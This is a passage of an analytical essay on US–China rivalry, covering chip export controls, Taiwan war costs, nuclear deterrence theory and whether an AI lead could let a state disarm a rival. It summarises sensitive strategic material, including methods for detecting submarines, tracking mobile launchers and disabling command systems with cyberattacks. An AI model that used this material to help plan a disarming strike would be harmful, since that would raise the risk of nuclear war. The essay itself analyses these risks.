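On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tested the truce by limiting sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, so that companies from China and other embargoed countries could not train advanced models on them. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Trump was due in China that week. American officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

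An obvious way for China to retaliate was to let the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. These materials are important for semiconductors and weapons. But on 24 November China extended the suspension by two months, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. It kept the separate ban on sales to the American military.

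In each of these episodes, at least one side held back a measure that would have done great harm within weeks. This is some evidence that mutual leverage restrains governments, but it is not strong. There were only a few episodes, neither government had to decide whether to go to war, and both leaders had other reasons to want a deal, including falling stock markets, American farm exports and the summits themselves.

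The same leverage also sped up the separation. Each government held back its most harmful measures while working to become less vulnerable to the other's. In July 2025 the US Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In September the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

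A magnet shortage stops factories within weeks, whereas a chip embargo does its damage over years because the chips a country already owns keep running. China therefore has more leverage in a sudden crisis. Neither side can expect its leverage to last, but the American advantage will probably last longer. Other countries know how to refine rare earths, though doing so is dirty and unprofitable at Chinese prices, while no Chinese firm has yet matched the most advanced chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

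### Selling chips to China again

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports to China in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began reviewing licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change, set out in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covered Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation. In May, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

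A House of Representatives committee later released the licensing records. They show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But the records, dated 11 May, list the approved chips as not shipped, and Nvidia has said it stopped sending H200s to China.

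The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes such sales. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. This is a good argument against the sales if the United States aims to stay ahead. But a supply that would take years to replace is also a large addition to $T$, which supports the sales if the aim is to give Chinese leaders something to lose. The United States cannot fully achieve both aims, and since 2022 it has mostly chosen to stay ahead.

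The extra restraint would also be weaker than it looks. Chips that had already arrived would keep working after war broke out, so China would lose only future deliveries, repairs and software support. The rules have also changed several times in two years, so China's government has little reason to count on future deliveries.

### What a war over Taiwan would cost

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and published estimates of the economic cost are very large. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics modelled a war between the two countries over the island and a year-long Chinese blockade of it. The table gives the estimated change in GDP in the first year of each scenario.

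| | Taiwan | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | −40% | −16.7% | −6.7% | −10.2% |
| Blockade | −12.2% | −8.9% | −3.3% | −5% |

A war would cost the world an estimated total of around $10 trillion. This assumes that the fighting stops Taiwan's chip production and cuts China off from its main trading partners, and that financial markets fall sharply. China would lose about $3 trillion, more than seven times its goods trade with the United States in 2025. Bilateral trade figures alone are therefore a very poor measure of what a Chinese leader would put at risk.

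Other estimates differ because they count different things. Rhodium Group, a research firm, calculated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or military response. In October 2024, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a conflict in an unnamed region, with damaged infrastructure and blocked shipping lanes, would cause losses of $14.5 trillion over five years.

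Bloomberg's figures are almost three years old. The United States and China now trade less with each other, which would reduce the loss, but the American economy relies much more on Taiwan. The US goods deficit with the island roughly doubled in 2025 to nearly $150 billion, largely because American companies were buying computers and chips for AI. In July 2026, US computer imports from all countries rose by $6.9 billion over the previous month, and imports of computer accessories rose by $6.6 billion, according to the US Census Bureau. An estimate made today would probably show a larger loss for the United States and might show a smaller one for China.

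Besides $T$, these totals include the physical destruction of Taiwan's economy, which a leader in Beijing might count as damage to the prize. They cover only the first year, and a leader who expects to hold the island for generations may accept one terrible year. Still, even a fraction of a 16.7 percent loss would be worse than any recession China has had since the 1970s.

The size of $T$ matters most when a leader expects an attack to stay non-nuclear. In the worked example, trade changes the decision only when there is no chance of retaliation. A Chinese leader might assume that a blockade carries very little nuclear risk, in which case deterrence would have to come mostly from the economic losses.

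### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

The idea that Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack is best known as the "silicon shield", a name the journalist Craig Addison gave it in 2000. The shield is supposed to work in two ways. China needs Taiwan's chips, so it would hurt itself by attacking. The United States needs them too, so it would defend Taiwan, which would make a Chinese victory less likely and a nuclear war more likely.

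American export controls have reduced what China would lose if a war cut off its supply of chips from Taiwan. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and has since stopped making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in general. China still buys large quantities of less advanced Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and appliances, so its losses would still be heavy. But it no longer has much supply to lose in AI, where it competes hardest with the United States.

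The second part may weaken as well. TSMC is building factories in Arizona and plans to invest $165 billion in them. If they eventually supply most of the chips American companies need, Chinese leaders may think the United States is less likely to fight for Taiwan. That would raise their estimate of $p$ in the inequality and lower their estimate of $r$. However, the factories depend on TSMC's engineers and research in Taiwan, and for some years they will make only a minority of the company's advanced chips.

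Seizing Taiwan's chip factories seems unlikely to give an invader control of the supply of AI chips, although some people argue that this prospect has turned the factories from a deterrent into a reason to invade. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, software and repairs. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the factories itself, so that an invader could expect to gain nothing from them.

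A better argument that AI makes Taiwan's chip factories a target is that China could gain from closing them, without needing to run them. If American companies get almost all their AI chips from Taiwan and Chinese companies get hardly any, a war that closed the factories would narrow the American lead. The threat to destroy them would then no longer deter China, which might even welcome their destruction.

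But the wish to close the factories is unlikely to start a war by itself. The chips that American companies already own would keep running, so China would have to fight a full war for a slow reduction in the lead. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the island's chip industry, so Chinese leaders would mostly be weighing other considerations. The wish modestly increases $W$ in the inequality, which matters only to a leader who is already close to attacking.

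### Whether Chinese chips weaken the restraint

China would have less to fear from a break with the West if it could make all the AI chips it needs, but it is still far from that point. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate the buildings' power capacity, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips are inside.

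They estimated the Horinger site's computing power as equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Counting each chip as one H100, the 879,000 chips covered by the American licences would have supplied about eleven times the Horinger site's estimated capacity.

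Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit the improvements that matter most.

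China can nonetheless do useful AI work with its own chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, already handles substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. In a two-hour sample, the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and produced about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user. These figures come from DeepSeek, and the system was faster because it reused stored results for most of the input. They also cover only running a finished model, which is easier to move to new chips than training one. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

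War would therefore cost Chinese leaders little trade in advanced AI chips, because little remains. American controls reduced that trade more than Huawei's progress did. Domestic chips would lower $T$ further by protecting China against the loss of the rest, but they would also raise $Q$, because a country that can build its own AI industry has less reason to expect that it will slowly lose if peace continues. If they lowered $T$ by 5 and raised $Q$ by 10, the leader in the earlier example would have less reason to attack. Deterrence would be weaker if China no longer depended on foreign chips but still could not make enough of its own to keep up, and Epoch AI's projections for 2028 look much like this.

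## How the ability to retaliate deters nuclear-armed states

Even economic losses as large as those from a Taiwan war might not stop a leader who values the prize highly enough. The other restraint is the threat of nuclear retaliation. In the worked example, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation, based on its chance ($r$) and damage ($N$), is ten times the loss from trade. Few people doubt that even a few dozen warheads would do severe damage to large cities, so most of the argument about deterrence concerns $r$, which depends on whether a country could still retaliate after an attack and whether the attacker thinks it would.

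### Punishment without victory

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, and it works only against a weaker enemy. The power to hurt makes the enemy prefer to give way. Two rivals' armies can cancel each other out, but both rivals can still be able to hurt each other terribly. Schelling wrote that nobody believed the Soviet Union could conquer New York or Chicago, but nobody doubted that it might destroy people and buildings there.

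Before 1945, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's armed forces before it could inflict the most harm on the population. Nuclear missiles make that unnecessary. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that this matters more than the power of the explosions, because it breaks the link between a country's size and its ability to defend itself. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half as many people as South Korea and 7 percent as many as the United States. Without a strong ally, such a country would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, and that thousands of extra American warheads have given the United States no noticeable power to coerce it. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed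 rival.

However, nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had a defence treaty with China for most of that time, and Fearon himself notes that a conventional missile barrage could devastate nearby Seoul. Nuclear weapons probably made an invasion even less likely, but the case doesn't show by how much.

### Why survival matters more than numbers

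A large nuclear arsenal can be a weaker deterrent than a small one if fewer of its warheads would survive a surprise attack. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 warheads in places its enemy knows, and the attack destroys 99 percent of them, leaving 10. A country with only 100 warheads, all on hidden submarines, would have 50 left if the enemy found and destroyed half of them.

Nuclear powers protect their weapons in several ways, each with its own weakness.

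| Force | How it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | They hide at sea for months | Each one carries many warheads, and those in port are easy targets |
| Mobile launchers | They move between hiding places on land | An enemy may catch them in their garrisons or track them on the road |
| Silos | They are hardened and numerous, so an attacker must spend at least one accurate warhead on each | Their locations are known, which creates pressure to launch before an attack arrives |
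| Bombers | They can take off on warning and turn back later | They are vulnerable on the ground and must get past air defences |

Combining these forces makes an attacker's task harder, because it must defeat all of them at once. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of completely destroying each of three forces, and the outcomes were independent, it would destroy all three only 73 percent of the time. For the leader in the worked example, the remaining 27 percent chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 270, far more than the prize is worth. The outcomes might not be independent, though, because cutting a government off from its forces could disable all of them together, at least for a while.

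Some evidence from past crises suggests that having a survivable arsenal matters more than having a larger one. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win crises. When Higgins et al. recalculated the uncertainty in that result in *Survivability Not Superiority*, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. They found that having a survivable arsenal was most consistently associated with winning, but warn that nuclear crises are too rare to support firm conclusions.

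The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a state needs only enough survivable weapons to do unacceptable damage in retaliation, and that leaders can hardly miscalculate a war whose likely result is so obvious. Robert Jervis, also an American political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that secure retaliation meant neither superpower could gain a military victory worth having, so they should avoid war, have few crises and care less about who has more weapons.

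Governments have not entirely behaved as the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads and kept looking for ways to destroy each other's forces. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, reviews four books that use such policies to challenge the theory. This record counts against the prediction that MAD would calm the arms competition. It counts less against the prediction that matters here, that MAD would deter major war, because the superpowers never fought one against each other.

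### Why anyone would carry out the threat

Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's cities, retaliation cannot restore them and may provoke further strikes. Schelling pointed out that even a hundred million Soviet deaths would not help stop a Soviet attack on the United States. Survivors who coldly weighed the consequences might therefore choose not to retaliate, and an attacker who expected this would not be deterred.

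In practice, an attacker could hardly count on survivors staying so calm, since they might retaliate out of anger or because they had orders to. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and a state can also automate part of its response. To be deterred, the attacker needs only to think that retaliation is possible. In the worked example, where war and peace are equally good if retaliation is impossible, any chance of retaliation makes war the worse choice.

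The threat of nuclear retaliation is much less believable in response to a smaller attack. A government would probably not sacrifice its own cities over a border post, and its allies may doubt that it would do so for them. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina all attacked nuclear-armed countries or their territories. None of the four had nuclear weapons, so they could not have answered a nuclear response in kind, yet they evidently still thought one unlikely. It is therefore harder to predict whether a Chinese leader would fear nuclear war after attacking Taiwan than after attacking California.

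A state's threat to start a nuclear war that would certainly destroy it is hard to believe. Thomas Schelling argued that a state can instead make a "threat that leaves something to chance." It can put its forces on alert, send troops into a disputed area or fight a limited battle, each of which creates some risk that events will get out of control. A government may well be willing to run a 2 percent risk of disaster, and its opponent shares that risk.

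In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade after the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and American strategic forces went to their second-highest level of alert. Steward notes that Kennedy's top military advisers were urging an invasion, and that the Soviets probably already had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba to use against one. Neither leader wanted a nuclear war, but each further step could have led to one that neither government had ordered.

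### Crises as auctions in risk

Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side willing to run the greater risk wins, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as the balance of conventional power. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him.

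The inequality gives a simple version of the limit on each side's bid. Let $V$ be the difference, for one state, between getting its way and backing down. Ignoring other costs, the highest nuclear risk it should accept is

$$r_{max} = \frac{V}{N}$$

If a challenger values a disputed territory at 100 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, it would accept at most a 10 percent risk of war to get the territory. A defender who values the territory at 300 and would lose the same amount in a war would accept up to 30 percent. If both knew these numbers, the challenger would have no reason to start a crisis it was bound to lose. But each side usually has to guess how much the other cares, so both may raise the risk to find out. If the challenger gives up only at its limit, the two have already run a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. Unlike an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, this contest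 harms both sides if war breaks out.

The limit also depends on how much the challenger would lose by backing down. If it expected to lose 100, $V$ would be 200 and it would accept a risk of up to 20 percent. A state that believes its survival is at stake in the competition over AI could therefore be very hard to force into backing down.

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a series of mathematical models. In the early ones, states compete purely by raising the risk of nuclear war, and conventional strength plays little part. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) describes his 2015 model, which gives conventional force a larger role. A challenger chooses how much conventional force to use. More force gives it a better chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The defender then decides whether to raise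 the risk further.

Suppose a small incursion has a 40 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, while a full invasion has an 80 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. If the prize is worth 100 and a nuclear war would do 1,000 in damage, the expected value of the incursion is 40 − 10 = 30 and that of the invasion is 80 − 100 = −20, so the challenger should choose the incursion. Without the risk of nuclear war, the invasion would be better, at 80 compared with 40. In this example, the nuclear risk makes the war smaller but doesn't prevent it.

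### Fighting under the nuclear threshold

In 1965, Glenn Snyder described a related problem, now known as the stability-instability paradox. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Jervis doubted that the effect would be strong, because a challenger could never be sure that the fighting would stay under control.

The Kargil war of 1999 is the standard example of a war between nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. Pakistani soldiers disguised as Kashmiri fighters crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied positions on the Indian side. India fought to retake the positions but did not send its forces across the line. By some counts, more than 1,000 people died, enough for most researchers to call it a war.

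Snyder's argument suggests that Pakistan attacked because it did not expect a nuclear war. Powell's model suggests that Pakistan could attack because India feared one, and so would not use its larger army to full effect. Two leading scholars of the conflict disagree about why India held back, and Bailo and Goldsmith, who compare their claims, don't think the available evidence can settle the question. S. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief at the time, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly thinks that world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons did.

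Later crises show both the restraint and its limits. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*. Pakistan mobilised too, but the two countries did not go to war. Since then India has responded more forcefully to major attacks that it blames on Pakistan, with a ground raid in 2016, an air strike in 2019 and several days of missile, drone and air attacks in May 2025.

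The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan came close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) states that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Indian missiles did hit an air base near the headquarters that manages the Pakistani arsenal, but India denied striking a suspected nuclear storage site. Pakistan responded with conventional weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire after American officials intervened. Neither side tried to conquer the other, which is consistent with Fearon's view of what nuclear weapons prevent. But both went much further than they had in 2019, and neither could have known in advance where the other's limit was.

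### False alarms and near misses

Part of the danger comes from mistakes rather than leaders' decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some of the crew, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, a training simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

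These incidents partly support Mueller's doubts about purely accidental war. In 1979, officers checked the warning against data from other satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors would still have had to act on his report. But his decision rested more on judgment than on procedure, and the same warning would have been more believable in a crisis or a conventional war.

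Schelling's threat is believable only because governments cannot fully control what happens in a crisis, so some danger of accidents raises $r$ and discourages attacks. But false alarms also happen in peacetime, when they deter nobody and make nuclear war more likely.

### What the statistics show

To test whether nuclear weapons prevent war, several researchers have compared pairs of states year by year, roughly as others did to test the effect of trade. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and war become more likely when only one does. He also found that nuclear states take more risks in minor disputes with each other, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

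His implausibly large estimate implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 893,000 to 8,531,000. Bell and Miller (2013) traced the estimate to a computational error. The underlying difficulty, Steward explains, is that the data contained no war between two nuclear states. A standard regression then fits best when the odds of such a war are zero, so it cannot produce a sensible finite estimate.

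Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used a method designed for this problem, which pulls extreme estimates back towards more moderate ones. Steward gives their results with and without Kargil:

| Treatment of Kargil | Odds of war for non-nuclear pairs, relative to nuclear pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted as a war | 1.606 | 0.088 to 30.079 |
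| Counted as a war | 0.471 | 0.077 to 2.985 |

Pairs of states without nuclear weapons appear somewhat more likely to fight than nuclear-armed pairs if Kargil is not counted as a war, but about half as likely if it is. According to Steward, that classification depends on only about 100 battle deaths. The intervals around both estimates are also wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Bell and Miller found no significant effect of nuclear weapons on war between two nuclear states, but this does not show that the effect is zero.

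Pairs of nuclear states are also hard to compare with other pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 44 of them between 1954 and 2010, against 13,813 pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons. The nuclear pairs include allies such as Britain and France, while most of the non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. Nuclear pairs have a much higher average level of conflict, but this is at least partly because states with dangerous rivals are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller add that distance and the cost of conventional war also help to explain why nuclear states seldom fight each other.

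Comparing states with their own past avoids some of this. In a post for the political science blog Good Authority, Fearon compared how often countries were in disputes before and after they acquired nuclear weapons. The rate fell for China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain, and rose for the Soviet Union and South Africa. With controls for economic size and general trends, nuclear states had about 0.5 fewer disputes a year, though Fearon put little weight on the estimate. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, also points towards deterrence, finding that nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the targets of military disputes.

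Findings are mixed on the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear deterrence makes conflict below the nuclear level more likely. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, supports it with a formal model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly, for example through proxies. But Bell and Miller found little sign of extra low-level conflict between such states once they accounted for each pair's earlier history. Bailo and Goldsmith compared three nuclear rivalries with artificial counterparts built from similar non-nuclear pairs, and only one of the three fitted the paradox.

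### Eighty years without a nuclear exchange

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with very different levels of risk. The table shows how likely eighty years without nuclear war would be if the risk were the same every year.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Average frequency | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Once in 10,000 years | 99% |
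| 0.1% | Once in 1,000 years | 92% |
| 1% | Once in 100 years | 45% |
| 2% | Once in 50 years | 20% |
| 5% | Once in 20 years | 2% |

The record makes a 5 percent yearly chance of war hard to believe, but it is only weak evidence for a rate of one war in 1,000 years over one in 100. Steward likewise concludes that history is consistent with a nuclear war about once a century. He thinks the crises in Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil in 1999 came closest to nuclear war. If each had a 10 percent chance of becoming one, there was still a 73 percent chance that none would.

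The long peace provides even less evidence about $r$. No country has attempted a disarming strike or a full-scale invasion against a great power with survivable nuclear weapons, so $r$ can't be calculated from past cases. Leaders may have thought $r$ was high enough to deter them, or they may have had no strong wish to attack. In the worked example, an $r$ of either 1 percent or 10 percent is enough to deter a leader. With a prize of 200, however, the leader would attack at 1 percent and hold back at 10.

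### After New START

For fifteen years, New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, though inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement. The American government wants a new framework to include China, but no negotiations have begun in any format. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they did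 not agree to any limits on weapons. A similar dialogue that also includes Britain and France has produced no tangible arms control since 2010.

MAD still holds after the end of the treaty. Even under its limits, both countries had far more survivable warheads than retaliation requires, so adding more changes $r$ very little. China's growing arsenal probably makes its ability to retaliate more secure, which should make an American leader less willing to attack. But without inspections or limits, each government has to plan against what it fears the other two may be building. American planners also have to consider Russia and China together, and a force large enough to deter both may look to either one like preparation for a disarming strike.

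## Whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its silos, find its submarines and mobile launchers, keep surviving commanders from ordering a launch and shoot down any missiles they still launched. No country can do all of this to the United States, Russia or China today. Some analysts think a country with a large lead in AI could do it in the 2030s. This ability would lower $r$, the chance of retaliation in the inequality.

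Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could lower the cost. Fearon disagrees, as do Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who explained their doubts on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025.

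### Finding submarines

Submarines at sea are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean is noisy and modern submarines are very quiet. According to Winter-Levy, they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining many weak clues. Sonar can pick up faint sounds, magnetic sensors can detect a steel hull, and radar satellites can sometimes see the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. None of these is reliable alone, but software might detect when several of them point to the same place. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

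Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes the limits of each method of detecting submarines. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens to an eighth each time the distance doubles, and even a very sensitive Chinese detector from 2017 reached only about 6 kilometres. Laser pulses from satellites can reveal a submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or sea ice. Wakes are easiest to see when the submarine is shallow or moving fast. Pimpale accepts that no country can find all of another's submarines today and that no single method would be enough, but he thinks a country with a large AI lead could build a system combining several methods in two to four years.

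The Cold War is a partial precedent. The United States placed underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to reach the open Atlantic, and sent ships and aircraft after the ones it heard. When longer-range missiles allowed the Soviet submarines to stay near home, American submarines followed them there. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said that his staff knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Winter-Levy agrees that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but says the American advantage never made a disarming strike possible.

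Navies can respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or by sending their real submarines deeper and slower. Russia and China keep theirs in defended home waters, where warships and fixed sensors can catch a drone following one. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that missile submarines could even move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. Tom Stefanick, who studied both how submarines are found and how they hide in 2025, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least twenty years. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right about ordinary technological progress, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead.

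*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes what such a jump might look like. In its scenario, AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030, so the field makes a century's worth of normal progress in a decade. Before the last of twelve new American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level anyone had expected by the time that submarine retired.

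This is a scenario, not a forecast, and it omits that faster research does not make a submarine give off a stronger signal, that sensors still need trials at sea, and that the same research could help navies hide their submarines. But the mismatch in development speed is real. Software can improve within months, while Pimpale estimates that a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI.

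### Tracking mobile launchers

Unlike the United States, Russia and China also keep some long-range missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of these trucks sit in garrisons at known locations, so a surprise attack could destroy them without AI. In a crisis the trucks disperse along roads and into shelters.

AI is well suited to finding mobile missile launchers. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and they have plenty of pictures of launchers to train software on, since China displays them in parades. Software that picked out likely launchers would shrink the area an attacker had to search and bombard. Radar satellites can already detect moving trucks through cloud and at night, but they now pass over a given region only about every half hour, which gives a launcher time to move between shelters unseen. The United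 States plans to start launching satellites in 2028 for a constellation that would watch continuously.

An attacker would still have to find every launcher deep inside enemy territory at nearly the same time, and mountains hide some roads from radar. The defender's best responses are also cheap. Lalwani mentions dummy trucks and netting over roads. Pimpale thinks tunnels of metal mesh and opaque cloth would block both radar and ordinary cameras, and that a government could build them on remote roads within weeks or months. The attacker might then use lasers to detect engine exhaust leaking through the mesh, and the defender might respond by sealing the tunnels or switching to electric trucks.

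Pimpale points out that by this stage the defender has turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. But he accepts that many launchers inside such a tunnel network would survive, and $r$ depends on how many do. The danger is greater before the tunnels exist, especially if the defender doesn't know that its launchers have become visible.

### Disabling command systems

An attacker might also try to stop a rival from launching its weapons, and would not need AI to do it. Retaliation requires sensors to detect an attack, leaders to understand it and decide how to respond, and crews to receive and carry out their orders. A delay at any of these steps could give the attacker time to destroy missiles in their silos. Missiles fired on low paths from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes, and in 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press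 thought Russian leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to respond.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks both the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's ability to retaliate and the hardest to assess. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown how well AI can find weaknesses in software. But the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, with many backups, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An intruder would have to stay inside the networks undetected for a long time, and a government that detected the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was starting. The intruder would also have to test its software on a copy of the target, which would be only as accurate as the intruder's knowledge of a closely guarded network.

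Fearon adds that disabling communications works only temporarily, so the attacker must still destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recover. He expects states to isolate their nuclear networks more thoroughly and to confirm orders with random codes printed on paper. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly argue that the weapons themselves can run on 1950s technology and do not connect to a network that an outsider could hack.

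Some forces can retaliate even after their government is gone. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that may order them to do so. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, while Pimpale says it only gave officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Either way, destroying the leadership in Moscow would not have ruled out retaliation.

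### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence would matter most after an attack that had already destroyed most of the rival's weapons. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect the whole country from long-range missiles, and each has an estimated 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent, if the interceptors' failures were independent. At that rate, all 44 would be used up on eleven warheads, while a single submarine can carry as many as 200.

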